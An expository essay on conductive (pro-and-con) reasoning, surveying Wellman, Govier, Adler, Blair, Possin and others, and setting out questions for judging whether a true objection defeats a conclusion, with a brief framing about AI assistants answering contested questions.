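# Conductive reasoning: weighing reasons for and against, and its use in AI answers to contested questions

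## What a conductive argument is

Conductive reasoning reaches a conclusion by weighing the reasons for it against the reasons against it, when neither side amounts to proof. The American philosopher Carl Wellman named it in *Challenge and Response*, his 1971 book about how people justify moral judgments. In what is probably his best-known example, a speaker admits that a parent's lawn needs cutting but still advises the parent to take their son to the cinema, because the film is ideal for children and leaves town tomorrow.

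The advice seems sound, but the grass is still long and the parent still has a reason to cut it, which is why it would be natural to do so the next morning. If the film were running all week, the long grass might well be enough reason to mow that afternoon instead.

A consideration is a fact or claim offered as a reason for or against a conclusion, and its weight is how much it counts in the case at hand. A counterconsideration is a consideration against the conclusion that the arguer accepts as true and relevant, as the speaker accepts the point about the lawn. An objection is any point that someone raises against a position, whether or not it is correct. One consideration outweighs another when it counts for more, without making the other false or irrelevant. An objection defeats a conclusion when counting it leaves the conclusion without support.

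Most people can decide about the lawn without help, but weighing reasons is harder on a contested question. A contested question is one on which informed people disagree and no accepted method settles the answer, such as whether a country should legalise voluntary euthanasia. People now put such questions to AI assistants, which are programs that answer requests in ordinary language. They run on language models, systems that have learned to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. An assistant that gives an answer has to deal with the reasons on each side. If a user then raises a true objection, the assistant can keep, adjust or drop its answer, but no proof shows which of these is right.

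### Wellman's definition and examples

Wellman's definition, which Blair (2011), in *A critical examination and development of Wellman's theory of conductive argument*, quotes and takes apart, has four conditions:

1. The conclusion is about an individual case.
2. The reasoner draws it non-conclusively, so the premises (the statements the reasoner starts from) support it without guaranteeing it.
3. Those premises are about the same case.
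4. The reasoner does not appeal to any other case.

The advice about the film meets these conditions. Both the advice and the reasons for it concern one parent on one afternoon, and the parent could accept every reason and still stay at home without self-contradiction. The fourth condition excludes analogy. If the speaker had argued that the boy would love this film because he loved the last two from the same studio, the argument would have relied on experience of other cases. Wellman held that the link between premises and conclusion in conduction is "entirely a priori", meaning that the reasoner finds it by thinking about what counts in favour of what, rather than by collecting past instances.

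Paglieri (2013), in *Critical Review of Conductive Argument*, traces the name "conductive" to the Latin *conducere*, to bring together. It has nothing to do with heat or electricity, and Paglieri complains that it makes a simple subject obscure to anyone outside the field.

Wellman sorted conductive arguments into three patterns, according to how many reasons they give and on which side. The first gives a single reason for the conclusion, as in the argument that you ought to help him because he has been very kind to you. The second gives several reasons for the conclusion, as when a reader calls a book bad because it fails to hold their interest, is full of vague description and has a very implausible plot. The third also includes reasons against the conclusion. The lawn example follows this pattern, as does Wellman's verdict that a man is morally good, despite being tactless and nonconformist,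 because of his underlying kindness and real integrity.

The patterns differ less than they seem to. Wellman remarked that someone who gives one reason could almost always have given others, and that someone who gives several has probably left out something on the other side. Blair infers that the shorter forms are usually cut-down versions of a full weighing of reasons for and against, and would keep the word "conductive" for arguments that state both sides.

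Counts of real arguments fit that reading fairly well. Hitchcock (2013), in *Appeals to Considerations*, uses a sample of 50 arguments from books in a university library and another of 37 from callers to radio talk shows. Broadly conductive arguments made up 28 per cent of the first sample and 49 per cent of the second. But most of these simply listed the merits or faults of a thing and then judged it or recommended something. The categories Hitchcock kept for pros and cons cover at most 6 per cent of the book arguments and 3 per cent of the calls. The samples are too small for the exact figures to mean much (3 per cent of 37 is one caller), but they suggest that people give reasons all the time and seldom state the opposing ones.

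People can agree on the reasons and still disagree on the verdict. Wellman called a piece of music beautiful, in spite of a certain dissonance, because of its dynamic quality and its ending. ICAR's *Conductive Argument*, a reference entry from a French linguistics laboratory, reverses the example so that the piece is ugly because of its dissonance, in spite of its dynamic quality and its ending. The two judgments consider the same features and differ only in how much weight they give them. The lawn example is harder to reverse. "The film is perfect for him and leaves tomorrow, but you ought to cut the grass" sounds odd because, according to the entry, mowing can easily wait. So some weighings leave more room for reasonable disagreement than others, however weights should be determined.

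### Why deduction and induction did not fit

Wellman argued against the common assumption that every argument is either deductive or inductive, and that moral conclusions in particular must be derived from general principles. He still thought deduction and induction both had a place in ethics. A deductive argument claims that its conclusion follows necessarily, and in ethics it typically applies a principle to a case: all theft is wrong, this is theft, so this is wrong. Wellman used "induction" to mean testing a hypothesis by its consequences. For example, someone who believes that lying is always wrong can ask whether it would be wrong to lie to a murderer about where the intended victim is hiding. If the answer is plainly no, that counts against the belief.

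In the argument "you should return the book, because you promised to," the speaker neither cites a principle nor tests one. A defender of deduction can reply that the speaker has left a premise unstated and that the analyst need only add it. *Two Unreceived Views about Reasoning and Argument* (Govier, 1987) sets out Wellman's answer, which is to try adding the premise and see what happens.

Adding the premise "People should always keep their promises" makes the argument valid, but the premise is false, because nobody has to keep a promise that kidnappers extorted. "People should keep their promises, other things being equal" is more plausible, but to apply it to the borrowed book, one must already have judged whether anything releases the borrower from the promise. The premise was supposed to supply that judgment. The analyst could instead try to list the circumstances in which promises bind,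 but nobody can complete that list in advance. Adding premises works even less well when an argument has several reasons, because each reason, with its own added principle, becomes a separate proof, and any one proof makes the others unnecessary.

Wellman's answer depends on his belief that arguments like the one about the book sometimes justify their conclusions as they stand. If they do, and if the deductive version needs a premise that nobody can justify, then the deductive version cannot be what makes the original a good argument. Someone could reject Wellman's belief, but they would also have to reject a great deal of ordinary moral reasoning.

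Conductive arguments also differ from induction in the more familiar sense, reasoning from what one has observed to what one has not, because no separate observation can test their conclusions. Hitchcock illustrates the difference with two cases. A woman who notices a late period and several other symptoms may infer that she is probably pregnant, and a test can then show whether she is right. A hotel reviewer who cites features such as the setting and the clean beach, and concludes that the resort is worth going back to, has no such test, because being worth going back to consists in features like these. The same is true of the film example. By evening the parent will know whether the boy enjoyed himself, which bears on how good the advice was, but no observation will separately show whether the parent ought to have gone.

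### What Trudy Govier added

Wellman's account attracted little notice for years. The Canadian philosopher Trudy Govier did more than anyone to change that, in a series of articles and in all seven editions of a textbook on argument. She kept his central idea of separate reasons, for and against, that fall short of proof, but dropped much of the rest. She found his definition of induction needlessly odd because it excludes reasoning from past experience to a future case. She also dropped his requirement that the conclusion concern an individual case.

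Wellman had noticed that conduction occurs outside ethics, for instance when people apply a word because of a family resemblance, a loose overlap of features with no single feature in common. Govier emphasized this much more. One of her own examples is about whether to classify David Hume as a sceptic. He argued that our basic beliefs lack rational justification, which is a reason to call him one. But he attacked the classical sceptics and held that we are as much determined to believe as to think and feel, so on the whole he was not one. Another example comes from a critic who finds an incestuous undertone in *Wuthering Heights*, citing a string of marriages between people who are nearly family and the book's savage mood, which would suit such a theme.

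Her strongest example is the choice between scientific theories. Philosophers of science disagree about exactly which virtues a theory should have, but every list has more than one. The virtues include fit with the evidence, explanatory value, simplicity, predictive power and consistency with established theories. Rival theories almost always do better on some virtues and worse on others, so scientists have to weigh the virtues to choose between them. Conduction is therefore used well beyond matters of taste and morals.

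Conclusions about policy are general too. Fischer's *Wellman And Govier On Weighing Considerations In Conductive Pro And Contra Arguments* (2010) reproduces in full Govier's textbook argument for legalising voluntary euthanasia. Govier gives four reasons for the change: responsible adults should be able to choose whether to live or die, many patients would escape unbearable pain, social costs would fall, and relatives would not have to watch an intolerable and undignified death. Govier then grants two points against it, that there is some danger of abuse and that nobody knows for certain that a cure will not turn up.

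Govier holds that each reason in an argument like this bears on the conclusion separately. If legalisation turned out not to save any money, the relief of pain would count as much as before. By contrast, the premises "every film at the Rex leaves town tomorrow" and "this film is at the Rex" support the conclusion that this film leaves tomorrow only when taken together. Logicians call premises that depend on each other in this way linked, and premises that give separate support convergent.

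It can be hard to tell whether the reasons in a real example are independent, as Wellman's cinema example shows. *A Dialectical View on Conduction* (Yu and Zenker, 2019) treats its two reasons for going as independent: the film's suitability is a reason to see it at all, and its departure is a reason to see it today. But if the film were dreadful, its leaving soon would be no reason to go, so it is doubtful that the departure carries any weight by itself. The reasons for calling the book bad are more clearly independent, since its plot would be implausible however vivid the descriptions were.

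In addition to separate reasons, Govier requires that the premises not entail the conclusion, either singly or together. This excludes arguments that offer several independent proofs of the same conclusion, as an arguer who expects resistance might.

She also added a distinction between two ways of acknowledging a counterconsideration, or reason against the conclusion. An arguer can do so weakly, by mentioning that some people would see a danger of abuse, or strongly, by admitting that the danger exists and counts against the proposal. Hitchcock points out that if the reasons in favour proved the conclusion outright, nothing could count against it, so anyone who strongly acknowledges a counterconsideration also grants that the case falls short of proof.

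On Govier's analysis, as Hitchcock spells it out, the arguer claims that each reason supports the conclusion, that each strongly acknowledged counterconsideration counts against it, and that the reasons in favour suffice despite the counterconsiderations. The euthanasia argument has four reasons and two such counterconsiderations, so it makes seven claims, and a critic can dispute any of them. The last claim, that the reasons suffice, rests on what theorists call the on-balance premise, which is that the reasons for the conclusion outweigh the reasons against it. Arguers often leave this premise unstated.

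### What happens when a premise is added

The argument about the Rex is deductively valid, and no further information can change that. If we add that the boy has already seen the film, or that the lawn needs mowing, it still follows that the film leaves tomorrow. This property is called monotony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* explains that adding premises cannot make a conclusion stop following. If the cinema announces an extra week, the conclusion is false, but only because one of the premises was false, and the inference is still valid.

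If the boy in Wellman's argument has already seen the film, the case for going largely collapses, even though everything the speaker said is still true. Yu and Zenker give this example and two more, in which the parent is preparing the property for a sale that day or has grounded the boy. The sale strengthens the case against going, because it makes cutting the lawn more important while leaving the film as attractive as before. The case for going was already good enough, but it gets stronger if the boy's closest friend is going too.

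The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* calls reasoning "defeasible" when it is rationally compelling but not deductively valid, so that further information may defeat it. Conductive and inductive arguments are both defeasible, so defeasibility distinguishes conductive arguments only from deductive ones.

A new consideration can change someone's confidence in a conclusion without reversing it. A parent might have a credence (degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.9 that they ought to go to the film, hear that it will probably be back next month, lower their credence to 0.7, and still go.

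The conclusion of a conductive argument depends on values, but new information can also change it. The parent with a house to sell cares about the boy and the property as much as an hour earlier, yet the news that buyers are coming at four has changed what the parent ought to do. Examples like this don't support the sharp distinction in ICAR's entry between conduction and default reasoning, in which a conclusion stands until contrary information arrives. The entry bases that distinction on the claim that conduction depends on values and not on information as such.

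## Whether weighing pros and cons is a separate kind of argument

The advice about the film begins with a concession, "although your lawn needs cutting". Philosophers who think the advice is good disagree about how this clause relates to the rest. It might be part of the argument, as the two reasons for going are. It might be a comment on an argument that is complete without it. Or it might be a record of earlier deliberation, in which the speaker thought about the lawn and decided it could wait.

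Anyone who wants to check the advice has to decide whether the lawn is part of the argument, because that determines where a mistake could be. The decision also affects whether conductive arguments are a separate kind of argument. If the lawn is not part of the argument, only two reasons and a conclusion remain, which looks much less unusual.

### One argument written out three ways

With the lawn as a premise, the argument looks like this:

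1. Your lawn needs cutting (against).
2. The film is ideal for children (for).
3. The film leaves town tomorrow (for).
4. So you ought to take your son to the film.

A critic can deny any of the three facts, or deny that one of them counts in the direction marked. A critic who accepts all that and still thinks the parent should mow has no line to dispute, because no line compares the reasons. It is also odd to call the first line a premise, since premises normally support a conclusion and this argument would be stronger without that line.

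Bermejo-Luque (2019), in *The Appraisal of Conductions*, puts the lawn outside the argument. Slightly simplified, that version is:

- Concession: your lawn needs cutting.
1. The film is ideal for children and leaves town tomorrow.
2. Plausibly, if the film is ideal for children and leaves town tomorrow, you ought to take your son.
3. So, plausibly, you ought to take your son.

Here the critic can dispute the facts about the film or the "if" statement. The long grass is one reason to doubt the "if" statement, but so is anything else that bears on how to spend the afternoon, such as the boy having measles, whether or not the speaker mentioned it. If the grass turns out to be short, the speaker's concession was false, but the argument is unaffected.

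The last version makes the comparison explicit:

1. Your lawn needs cutting.
2. The film is ideal for children.
3. The film leaves town tomorrow.
4. The reasons for going outweigh the reason for staying at home to mow.
5. So you ought to take your son to the film.

Line 4 is the on-balance premise, a definite claim that the critic who would rather mow can deny. But it is very close to the conclusion, so anyone who doubts the conclusion will probably doubt line 4 too.

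### Adler's argument that nobody can argue this way

Adler (2013), in *Are Conductive Arguments Possible?*, argues that arguments of the kind Wellman and Govier describe are impossible. Adler considers only those in which counterconsiderations reduce the support for the conclusion, and treats them as ways of finding something out, not as moves in a debate. Adler died while the journal was reviewing the paper, so J. Anthony Blair, one of the reviewers, prepared the final version. Blair later wrote a reply.

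Blair (2013), in *Are conductive arguments really not possible?*, identifies two commitments that Adler considers incompatible. They are steps 2 and 3 here:

1. In a conductive argument the counterconsiderations take support away from the conclusion, just as the reasons in its favour add support.
2. The arguer reaches the conclusion without nullifying the counterconsiderations.
3. The arguer accepts the conclusion as true, which means believing it and detaching it from the premises.
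4. An "ought" conclusion holds only if something nullifies the considerations against it.
5. So no argument can satisfy both step 2 and step 3.

Nullifying a consideration leaves it with no force against the conclusion. Detaching a conclusion means asserting it by itself and relying on it from then on. For example, a parent who has detached "I ought to take him" stops thinking about the mower and looks up the time of the showing.

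The first two steps come from the definition of a conductive argument. Step 3 fits the way people talk. In the two samples of real arguments described earlier, Hitchcock found a qualified conclusion in only 5 of the 50 from books and 15 of the 37 from radio callers, and eight of those 15 callers had only said something like "I think" or "I believe". But an unqualified conclusion doesn't show that the speaker has no reservations. Adler concedes something like this in a note about a character called Jim, who may make a prediction about a delicate social matter without qualifying it, though both parties may take it to be qualified anyway.

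Step 4 is the most disputable part of the argument. It is attractive when the conclusion is about a matter of fact. A detective with a fingerprint that points to the butler should not announce that the gardener acted alone without an innocent explanation of the print. If the gardener did act alone, the print is misleading, so a detective who believes that conclusion is committed to believing that the print is misleading.

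Conclusions about what to do are different, because a fact can make an option worse even when one ought to choose it. Someone who decides that a country should legalise voluntary euthanasia, while admitting some danger of abuse, does not have to think the danger misleading. It remains a real drawback of the law even if the law is right. Adler could say that the danger no longer counts against the conclusion, only against the law, but the parent's case makes this hard to maintain. Suppose neither the lawn nor the boy's slight cold would be enough on its own to keep the family at home, but the two together would. If the lawn had lost all its force as a reason when the parent decided to go, it could not combine with a cold noticed an hour later. Adler could reply that the cold revives the lawn's force, but the parent would then need to remember how much force it used to have, which is much the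 same as its never having lost it.

Blair himself replies that Adler misreads the word "non-conclusive" in the definition. On Blair's account, the counterconsiderations weaken the argument, but the arguer need not add "probably" to the conclusion. A University of Windsor notice for one of Blair's public lectures describes the issue in ordinary terms, as whether an argument is still weaker than it would have been with the pros alone after someone has decided that the pros outweigh the cons. Blair thinks it is weaker but that the person can still believe the conclusion. People do this constantly, as when they believe a shop is open because the sign gives its hours, although a neighbour thought it had closed down.

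This seems right, but it leaves open how much opposition can remain before outright belief becomes unreasonable. Blair accepts that Adler's criticism leaves questions to answer. A parent who finds the two sides nearly equal can still act, but should have a credence not far above 0.5, and step 3 is false for that parent. Adler's argument works best against people who concede serious objections but talk as confidently as if there were none.

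Nullifying objections is nonetheless very common, and an argument may nullify some objections and outweigh others. Zenker (2011), in *Deduction, Induction, Conduction*, imagines an academic deciding to fly to a conference instead of taking the train. The points against flying are its environmental footprint, the tiring journey, the cost and the chance of lost luggage. The points in favour are that flying is fast, the traveller is overworked and can probably sleep on the plane, the department reimburses travel, and the traveller can pay to offset the footprint. Possin (2016), in *Conductive Arguments*, observes that three of the four points in favour only cancel three of the points against. Speed then has to outweigh only the chance of lost luggage.

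In the luggage example, Zenker's view is nearly the opposite of Adler's. Zenker suggests that anyone who claims to respect a counterconsideration must give it some weight, since otherwise acknowledging it is insincere.

### Whether the comparison should be a premise

Xie, in *The Notion of On-balance Premise Reconsidered*, reports wide agreement that an on-balance premise is implicit in every argument that draws a conclusion despite counterconsiderations. The argumentation theorist Hans Hansen set out the standard pattern, in which this premise follows the separate reasons and the conclusion reads "K, even though" the counterconsiderations hold. The extra premise creates a problem for defenders of conduction because it depends on the other premises. As Govier reluctantly admitted, an argument whose reasons were supposed to be independent now has linked premises.

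One of Possin's two objections is that the premise can be true and the conclusion still unsupported. If the reasons for a claim make it only 0.2 probable and the reasons against it make its denial only 0.1 probable, the first set outweighs the second, but nobody should believe the claim. This is a good point about belief, because a person can decline to believe either side. It has less force when someone has to choose between two actions. The parent must spend the afternoon somehow, and a slight advantage for the cinema is enough to settle the choice even if both options are dull.

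Possin's other objection borrows from Lewis Carroll's dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895). Achilles offers the Tortoise two premises from Euclid about the sides of a triangle and the conclusion that follows from them. The Tortoise accepts the premises but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles adds a third premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. Once Achilles adds it, the Tortoise wants a fourth premise to connect all three to the conclusion, and so on without end. Possin thinks the on-balance premise starts the same regress. Someone who already sees that the reasons for going are weightier doesn't need a premise saying so, and someone who doesn't see it can accept the premise and still ask why they should go.

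Hansen answered that only a general rule of inference starts an endless series, whereas the on-balance premise is a particular claim about one argument. Govier agreed. Possin points out that the Tortoise's premise was also particular, since it concerned the two sides of "this Triangle". Derek Allen, a philosopher at Toronto, instead replaced the premise with a warrant, a licence to draw the conclusion despite the counterconsiderations. Possin objects that this only asserts that the reasons legitimately lead to the conclusion, without explaining how.

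The regress shows that the on-balance premise isn't what makes the inference a good one. It doesn't settle whether arguers should state their comparison, but there is a good practical reason to do so, since a critic can then say which part of it is wrong. The comparison needs to be specific, though, because "the pros outweigh the cons" gives a critic almost nothing to assess.

A reviewer of Possin's article suggested a more informative kind of comparison, using a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Wreckage has trapped two people, White and Grey, and a rescuer can save either White's life or Grey's leg. The rescuer ought to save White, because dying would be a greater loss to White than losing a leg would be to Grey. This premise compares what the two people would lose, whereas Hansen's premise is about the rest of the argument. Possin replies that such a comparison is just an intermediate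 conclusion, which supports the verdict through a principle that one should cause the lesser loss. Even if that is correct, the comparison is useful. In the film example, it would be "the grass can wait until tomorrow and the film can't", which a critic can check against the cinema's programme.

### Whether these arguments are really inductive

Possin recognizes only two kinds of argument, deductive and inductive, and holds that a good inductive argument needs only premises that make its conclusion at least probably true. Conductive arguments don't guarantee their conclusions, so Possin classes them as inductive. Govier had already objected that "inductive" would then cover so many different things that the label would be almost uninformative. Possin replies that we can class conductive arguments as inductive and still study them in their own right, just as we can class dogs as animals and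 still study dogs.

Some of Possin's examples are persuasive. Govier used the term "conductive" for an argument that a woman would be a good manager because she has experience, handles people well and knows the business. Possin points out that these reasons are empirical claims about her past, which people use to predict how she will do. In another example, someone draws 1,000 marbles from a jar, putting each one back, finds that nine in ten are red and predicts that the next will be red. The marbles that were not red count against the prediction. If having a reason on the other side is enough to make an argument conductive, then this textbook induction is conductive too.

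Somebody can test the conclusions about the woman and the next marble by hiring her or drawing it, but there is no such test for the advice about the film. Possin can still say that the reasons make it probable that the parent ought to go, meaning that a sensible person would be highly confident of it. But that probability can't come from counting how often such advice has turned out right. So even on Possin's classification, only some of the arguments that theorists have called conductive can be checked by observation.

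Hitchcock draws the boundary at about that point but doesn't require the argument to be non-conclusive. Hitchcock calls these arguments "appeals to considerations". They conclude that something has a supervenient status, meaning a status that can't change unless some of the thing's other features do, as with the resort that was worth going back to. An appeal to considerations can therefore even be deductively valid. For example, zoologists define a reptile partly by descent from the most recent common ancestor of living turtles, crocodilians and lizards. Birds descend from that ancestor and meet the rest of the definition, so it follows with certainty that birds are reptiles.

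The definition also excludes some arguments that sound conductive. Hitchcock searched the web for the phrase "therefore on balance" and found an argument that someone's positive HIV test was probably a false alarm, because the person had run so little risk of infection. The balancing was a probability calculation, and the person either has the virus or does not, regardless of the result. The definition excludes Govier's own examples of economic forecasts and causal claims for the same reason. Its drawback is that it puts the bird and film examples in one class, although only the film example involves weighing. Long grass is a reason against going out, but no fact about birds counts against their being reptiles once they meet the definition of a reptile.

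Zenker tries to distinguish the types of argument by how adding or removing premises affects the support for a conclusion. A valid deduction stays valid whatever premises are added, as the argument about the Rex did, but not if it loses a premise it needs. In an induction, adding or removing any relevant premise must change the support. Zenker gives the example that Peter was born in Sweden and 90 per cent of Swedes are Protestants (a figure Zenker notes is untrue), so Peter is a Protestant. The argument gets much weaker if we add that Peter's parents emigrated from China 15 years ago. In a conductive argument, according to Zenker, adding or removing a relevant premise may change the support but doesn't have to, because the arguer can also revise the weights of the other premises. The academic who learns that the department will not pay the full fare can still think it fine to fly after deciding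 that saving time matters more than it first seemed.

This test is less decisive than it looks, because the support stays level only if the academic changes the weights as well as losing a reason for flying. With the weights fixed, losing the reason would reduce the support, as it would in an induction. And if arguers could revise the weights whenever they lost a reason, they would never have to give up a conclusion. Zenker recognises that revisions need rules and suggests some, such as using one scale for all the weights. Possin adds that people also judge for themselves how much the evidence counts in an induction. For example, someone might give little weight to the parents' emigration, reasoning that the family has probably adopted Swedish ways after 15 years.

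Zenker's distinction between probability and importance is more persuasive. Airports almost certainly lose bags sometimes, but this hardly matters to most travellers, whereas a crash is extremely unlikely but would matter enormously. Zenker's model of induction gives every premise the same constant weight, so it cannot represent this difference.

Bermejo-Luque defends conduction without numerical weights, using the linguistic normative model of argumentation. The model treats arguing as a compound speech act in which the speaker gives a reason and draws a conclusion from it. Each such act depends on an "if" statement that connects the two, and the kind of inference depends on how strongly the speaker means that statement to hold. If the speaker means it as a necessary truth, the inference is deductive. If the speaker means it as probable, as in "our currency is losing value, so very probably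 inflation will rise", the inference is inductive. With any other qualification, such as "plausibly", the inference is conductive.

On this model, conduction is a real type of inference, but it needs no special standard. For every argument, the critic asks whether the "if" statement holds as strongly as the speaker implied. In a conductive argument, answering that question still requires weighing the reasons. Bermejo-Luque says the "if" statement about the film is plausible only if the reasons for going really do outweigh the reasons against, and the model provides no method for finding out whether they do.

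### Conceding a point in order to persuade

If counterconsiderations are not premises, people must have some other reason for mentioning them. Xie (2017), in *Conductive Argument as a Mode of Strategic Maneuvering*, thinks the reason is mainly persuasion. In pragma-dialectics, a theory that treats argument as a discussion between people trying to resolve a disagreement, "strategic maneuvering" means trying to be reasonable and to win at the same time. An arguer who says "although your lawn needs cutting" appears to have looked at both sides, and the listener may assume that the arguer has already dealt with that objection.

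Xie tested this on 401 college students taking an introductory logic course. They compared two arguments, one with two reasons for a claim and one with the same reasons plus an "even though" clause giving two points against the claim. Most students, 324 (80.7 per cent), found the longer argument more persuasive. Only 43 (10.7 per cent) regarded the opposing points as reasons or premises in the argument. The most common explanation, from 159 students, was that the points made the argument look more thorough or objective. Another 76 said the points served as a foil for the reasons in favour.

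The first result suggests that conceding something can help an arguer, at least with this pair of arguments and these students. It should also worry anyone who grades arguments, since adding two points against a claim made most readers find the case for it more convincing. The second result is less informative about the structure of arguments, because students could easily deny that an opposing point is a "premise", a word most people use for something that supports a conclusion, and still think it affects how good the argument is. A reader who finds an argument more objective because it considers both sides may well be judging its quality and not just its presentation.

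Bermejo-Luque objects that people make concessions even when they have nobody to persuade. Someone who has been insulted may think it would be perfectly right to answer back but decide to keep quiet. It would be strange to describe this person as manoeuvring against themselves. Xie's account therefore can't cover every case, but the objection doesn't refute it for public argument, where speakers often do concede things for effect.

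### Arguments as the result of deliberation

Fairclough, in *"Conductive" argumentation in the UK fracking debate*, treats the concession as left over from an earlier process. The main example is a June 2015 debate at Lancashire County Council over the drilling company Cuadrilla's applications to extract shale gas by fracking (fracturing rock with high-pressure fluid). The council's planning officer recommended approval. The officer conceded that there would be noise, traffic, dust and a visible drill, but said that these would be temporary and that permit conditions could limit them. The councillors rejected the applications because they considered the impacts unacceptable.

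In Fairclough's account, people who deliberate well start by trying to find something wrong with each proposal. A critical objection, such as an unacceptable risk, eliminates a proposal whatever the reasons in its favour. People weigh pros and cons only afterwards, to choose among the proposals that survive. On this view, what looks like a conductive argument is a report that a proposal has some drawbacks but none that rules it out, and that no better alternative is available. Fairclough first called it "possibly" a category mistake to treat this as a type of argument, but dropped the "possibly" in a later chapter.

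The account explains why people treat some objections as disqualifying instead of adding them to a list of drawbacks, which the lawn example obscures. But weighing probably can't wait until the end. Fairclough allows that the same drawback can be critical for one person and minor for another. For example, one traveller may decide that the saving on a cheap flight outweighs a very early start, while another rules the flight out because of it. The second traveller might change their mind if the ticket were free, which would mean they had been weighing the early start against the price all along. Similarly, the planning officer set aside two local policies that counted against the drilling because, in the officer's view, other policies deserved more weight. Fairclough also concedes that when every option is unacceptable, people have to weigh them to find the least bad.

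Possin similarly thinks the supposed conductive argument is an "anemic" position paper, extracted from a full treatment of an issue. A full treatment would include objections to one's own arguments, replies to those objections, rival positions and criticisms of those positions. By this standard, the lawn argument is faulty because it raises an objection and never discusses it. Possin also thinks it absurd to count a long treatment as one argument, since John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* would then contain only one.

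Discussion can also change the proposal itself. Hitchcock observes that lawmakers considering voluntary euthanasia would normally rewrite the bill to reduce the danger of abuse, rather than weigh that danger against the benefits. Oregon's Death with Dignity Act, for example, lets terminally ill people obtain life-ending medication but requires a second doctor's confirmation, a repeated request and minimum waiting periods. A list of pros and cons for a fixed proposal leaves out the possibility of revising it, which is often the best option.

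The finished argument is still useful, because readers of the planning officer's recommendation were not present for the inquiries behind it and have to judge the text. But they can also ask which alternatives the officer considered and whether anyone tried to remove the drawbacks before accepting them.

### Which disagreements are about words

Bermejo-Luque points out that Wellman invented "conduction" as a technical term, so nobody can test a definition of it against agreed examples. Choosing the examples would assume the definition. We can only ask whether a definition is useful. That removes much of the dispute between Possin and Govier over the word "inductive". Bermejo-Luque accepts that one could count conductions as a kind of induction without changing the rest of the model, and Zenker says that conduction can, but need not, be a third basic category. Paglieri would settle part of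 the matter by using "pro/con argument" for the cases that nearly everyone discusses.

How many arguments there are is also mostly a matter of wording. Govier treats four reasons for a conclusion as one argument. Possin treats them as four, and compares the single argument to a pair of gloves, which is nothing more than the left glove and the right one. Govier replies that however we count, we still have to consider the four reasons together before deciding, and Possin agrees.

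The disagreement over whether to call the lawn a premise is harder to classify. Govier counts it as part of the arguer's case and Bermejo-Luque does not. Both think the lawn affects how good the advice is, but they differ over what the speaker has to answer for. Being wrong about the grass is a mistake in the argument if the lawn is part of the case, but harmless if the lawn is only a concession.

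The dispute between Adler and Blair is substantive because it affects how confident the parent should be. If accepting the conclusion means the uncut lawn no longer counts as a reason to stay at home, the parent can be as confident as if the grass were short. If the lawn still counts, the parent should be somewhat less confident, and another small reason to stay at home could be enough to change the decision. Fairclough's claim that some objections override other reasons and are never weighed also affects decisions, since a council that accepts it will stop at the first unacceptable impact without asking how much gas there is.

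## How an objection can be right and still not defeat a conclusion

If the uncut lawn still counts as a reason to stay at home, as Blair thinks, the parent can accept that objection as true and relevant and still take the boy to the film. If the boy has measles, that objection is just as true and relevant, but it ought to change the plan. So knowing that an objection is correct isn't enough to tell whether it defeats the conclusion.

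Suppose a doctor advises a 70-year-old woman to take an imaginary daily tablet that prevents strokes. In the tablet's trial, ten in every 100 people like her had a stroke within five years without it, and four in 100 had one with it. The tablet also caused serious stomach bleeding in two of every 100 people who took it. She would mind a serious bleed about as much as a stroke. The doctor tells her that the tablet can cause bleeding but that she should take it, because it will more than halve her risk of a stroke. The doctor's credence that this is good advice is 0.9.

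### Six questions to ask in order

When someone objects to the advice, the doctor can work through these questions:

1. Is the objection true?
2. Does it bear on this conclusion, or only on a stronger claim that nobody made?
3. Is it priced in, meaning that the position or its stated confidence already allows for it?
4. Does it break the link between a reason and the conclusion?
5. Does it lower the support for the conclusion without reversing it?
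6. Does it outweigh the reasons on the other side?

The order saves effort because nobody needs to weigh a false or irrelevant claim. Only the last two questions require weighing, and one comparison is enough to answer both.

Suppose a neighbour says the tablet destroys the kidneys, having confused it with another drug. The objection fails at question 1, but the doctor can do more than deny it. Van Laar (2014), in *Arguments that take Counterconsiderations into Account*, divides an objection into three claims: that the point is true, that it counts against the conclusion, and that it is enough to defeat the conclusion. An arguer can accept or deny each claim, which allows six possible replies, since a point that doesn't count against the conclusion can't be enough to defeat it. The doctor can say, "It doesn't harm the kidneys, but if it did I wouldn't prescribe it," which denies that the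 point is true and accepts the other two claims. This helps the patient more than a flat denial because she learns one of the facts on which the advice depends.

In Van Laar's example, someone calls a book a good buy. If the book is expensive, that counts against its being a good buy but not against its being a good book. In the medical case, the patient's son might point out that four in 100 people have a stroke despite taking the tablet. He is right, but this refutes only a promise of complete protection, which the doctor never made. If the doctor had said last week that the tablet would keep the patient safe, the son would have found a real mistake, and the doctor should withdraw that claim before defending the weaker one.

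The patient then reads in the leaflet that the tablet can cause bleeding. The doctor already allowed for two bleeds in 100 when arriving at a credence of 0.9, so raising the point again doesn't change that credence. If the figure in the leaflet is three in 100, only the extra one is new. A doctor can easily claim to have allowed for a point after only hearing of it. One who had really allowed for the bleeding would be more confident, perhaps 0.95, about a tablet that worked equally well without causing any.

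### Objections that break a link

Question 4 relies on a distinction that the American philosopher John Pollock introduced in the 1970s. *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (Pollock, 2001) illustrates it with an object that looks red. Its appearance is a good but fallible reason to think it is red. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion, such as a friend's report that the object looked white in daylight. An undercutting defeater, or undercutter, attacks the connection between the reason and the conclusion. If the object is under red lights, which can make things look red when they aren't, its appearance no longer supports the conclusion. But the lights are no reason to think the object is some other colour, since red things look red in red light too.

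Suppose a statistician notices that the people who took the tablet in the trial were on average ten years younger than those who didn't. Younger people have fewer strokes, so age alone may explain the difference between ten and four. But the doctor can't conclude that the tablet is useless, because a drug that worked would also have done well in such a trial.

Whether the advice still holds depends on what else supports it. If a second trial compared people of the same age and found the same benefit, the advice still holds. If there was only one trial, the doctor has no reason left to prescribe the tablet, and the risk of bleeding, which was too small to change the advice before, is now enough reason not to.

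People can't apply question 4 unless they know what their own view rests on. Someone who believes a wall is red because the painter said so needn't worry about the lighting. The philosopher Scott Sturgeon goes further, claiming that undercutters work only when combined with beliefs about what one's own beliefs are based on, and so work quite differently from rebutting defeaters. Casullo (2016), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, rejects this and defends Pollock. Whoever is right, the doctor needs to remember that the advice came from that trial.

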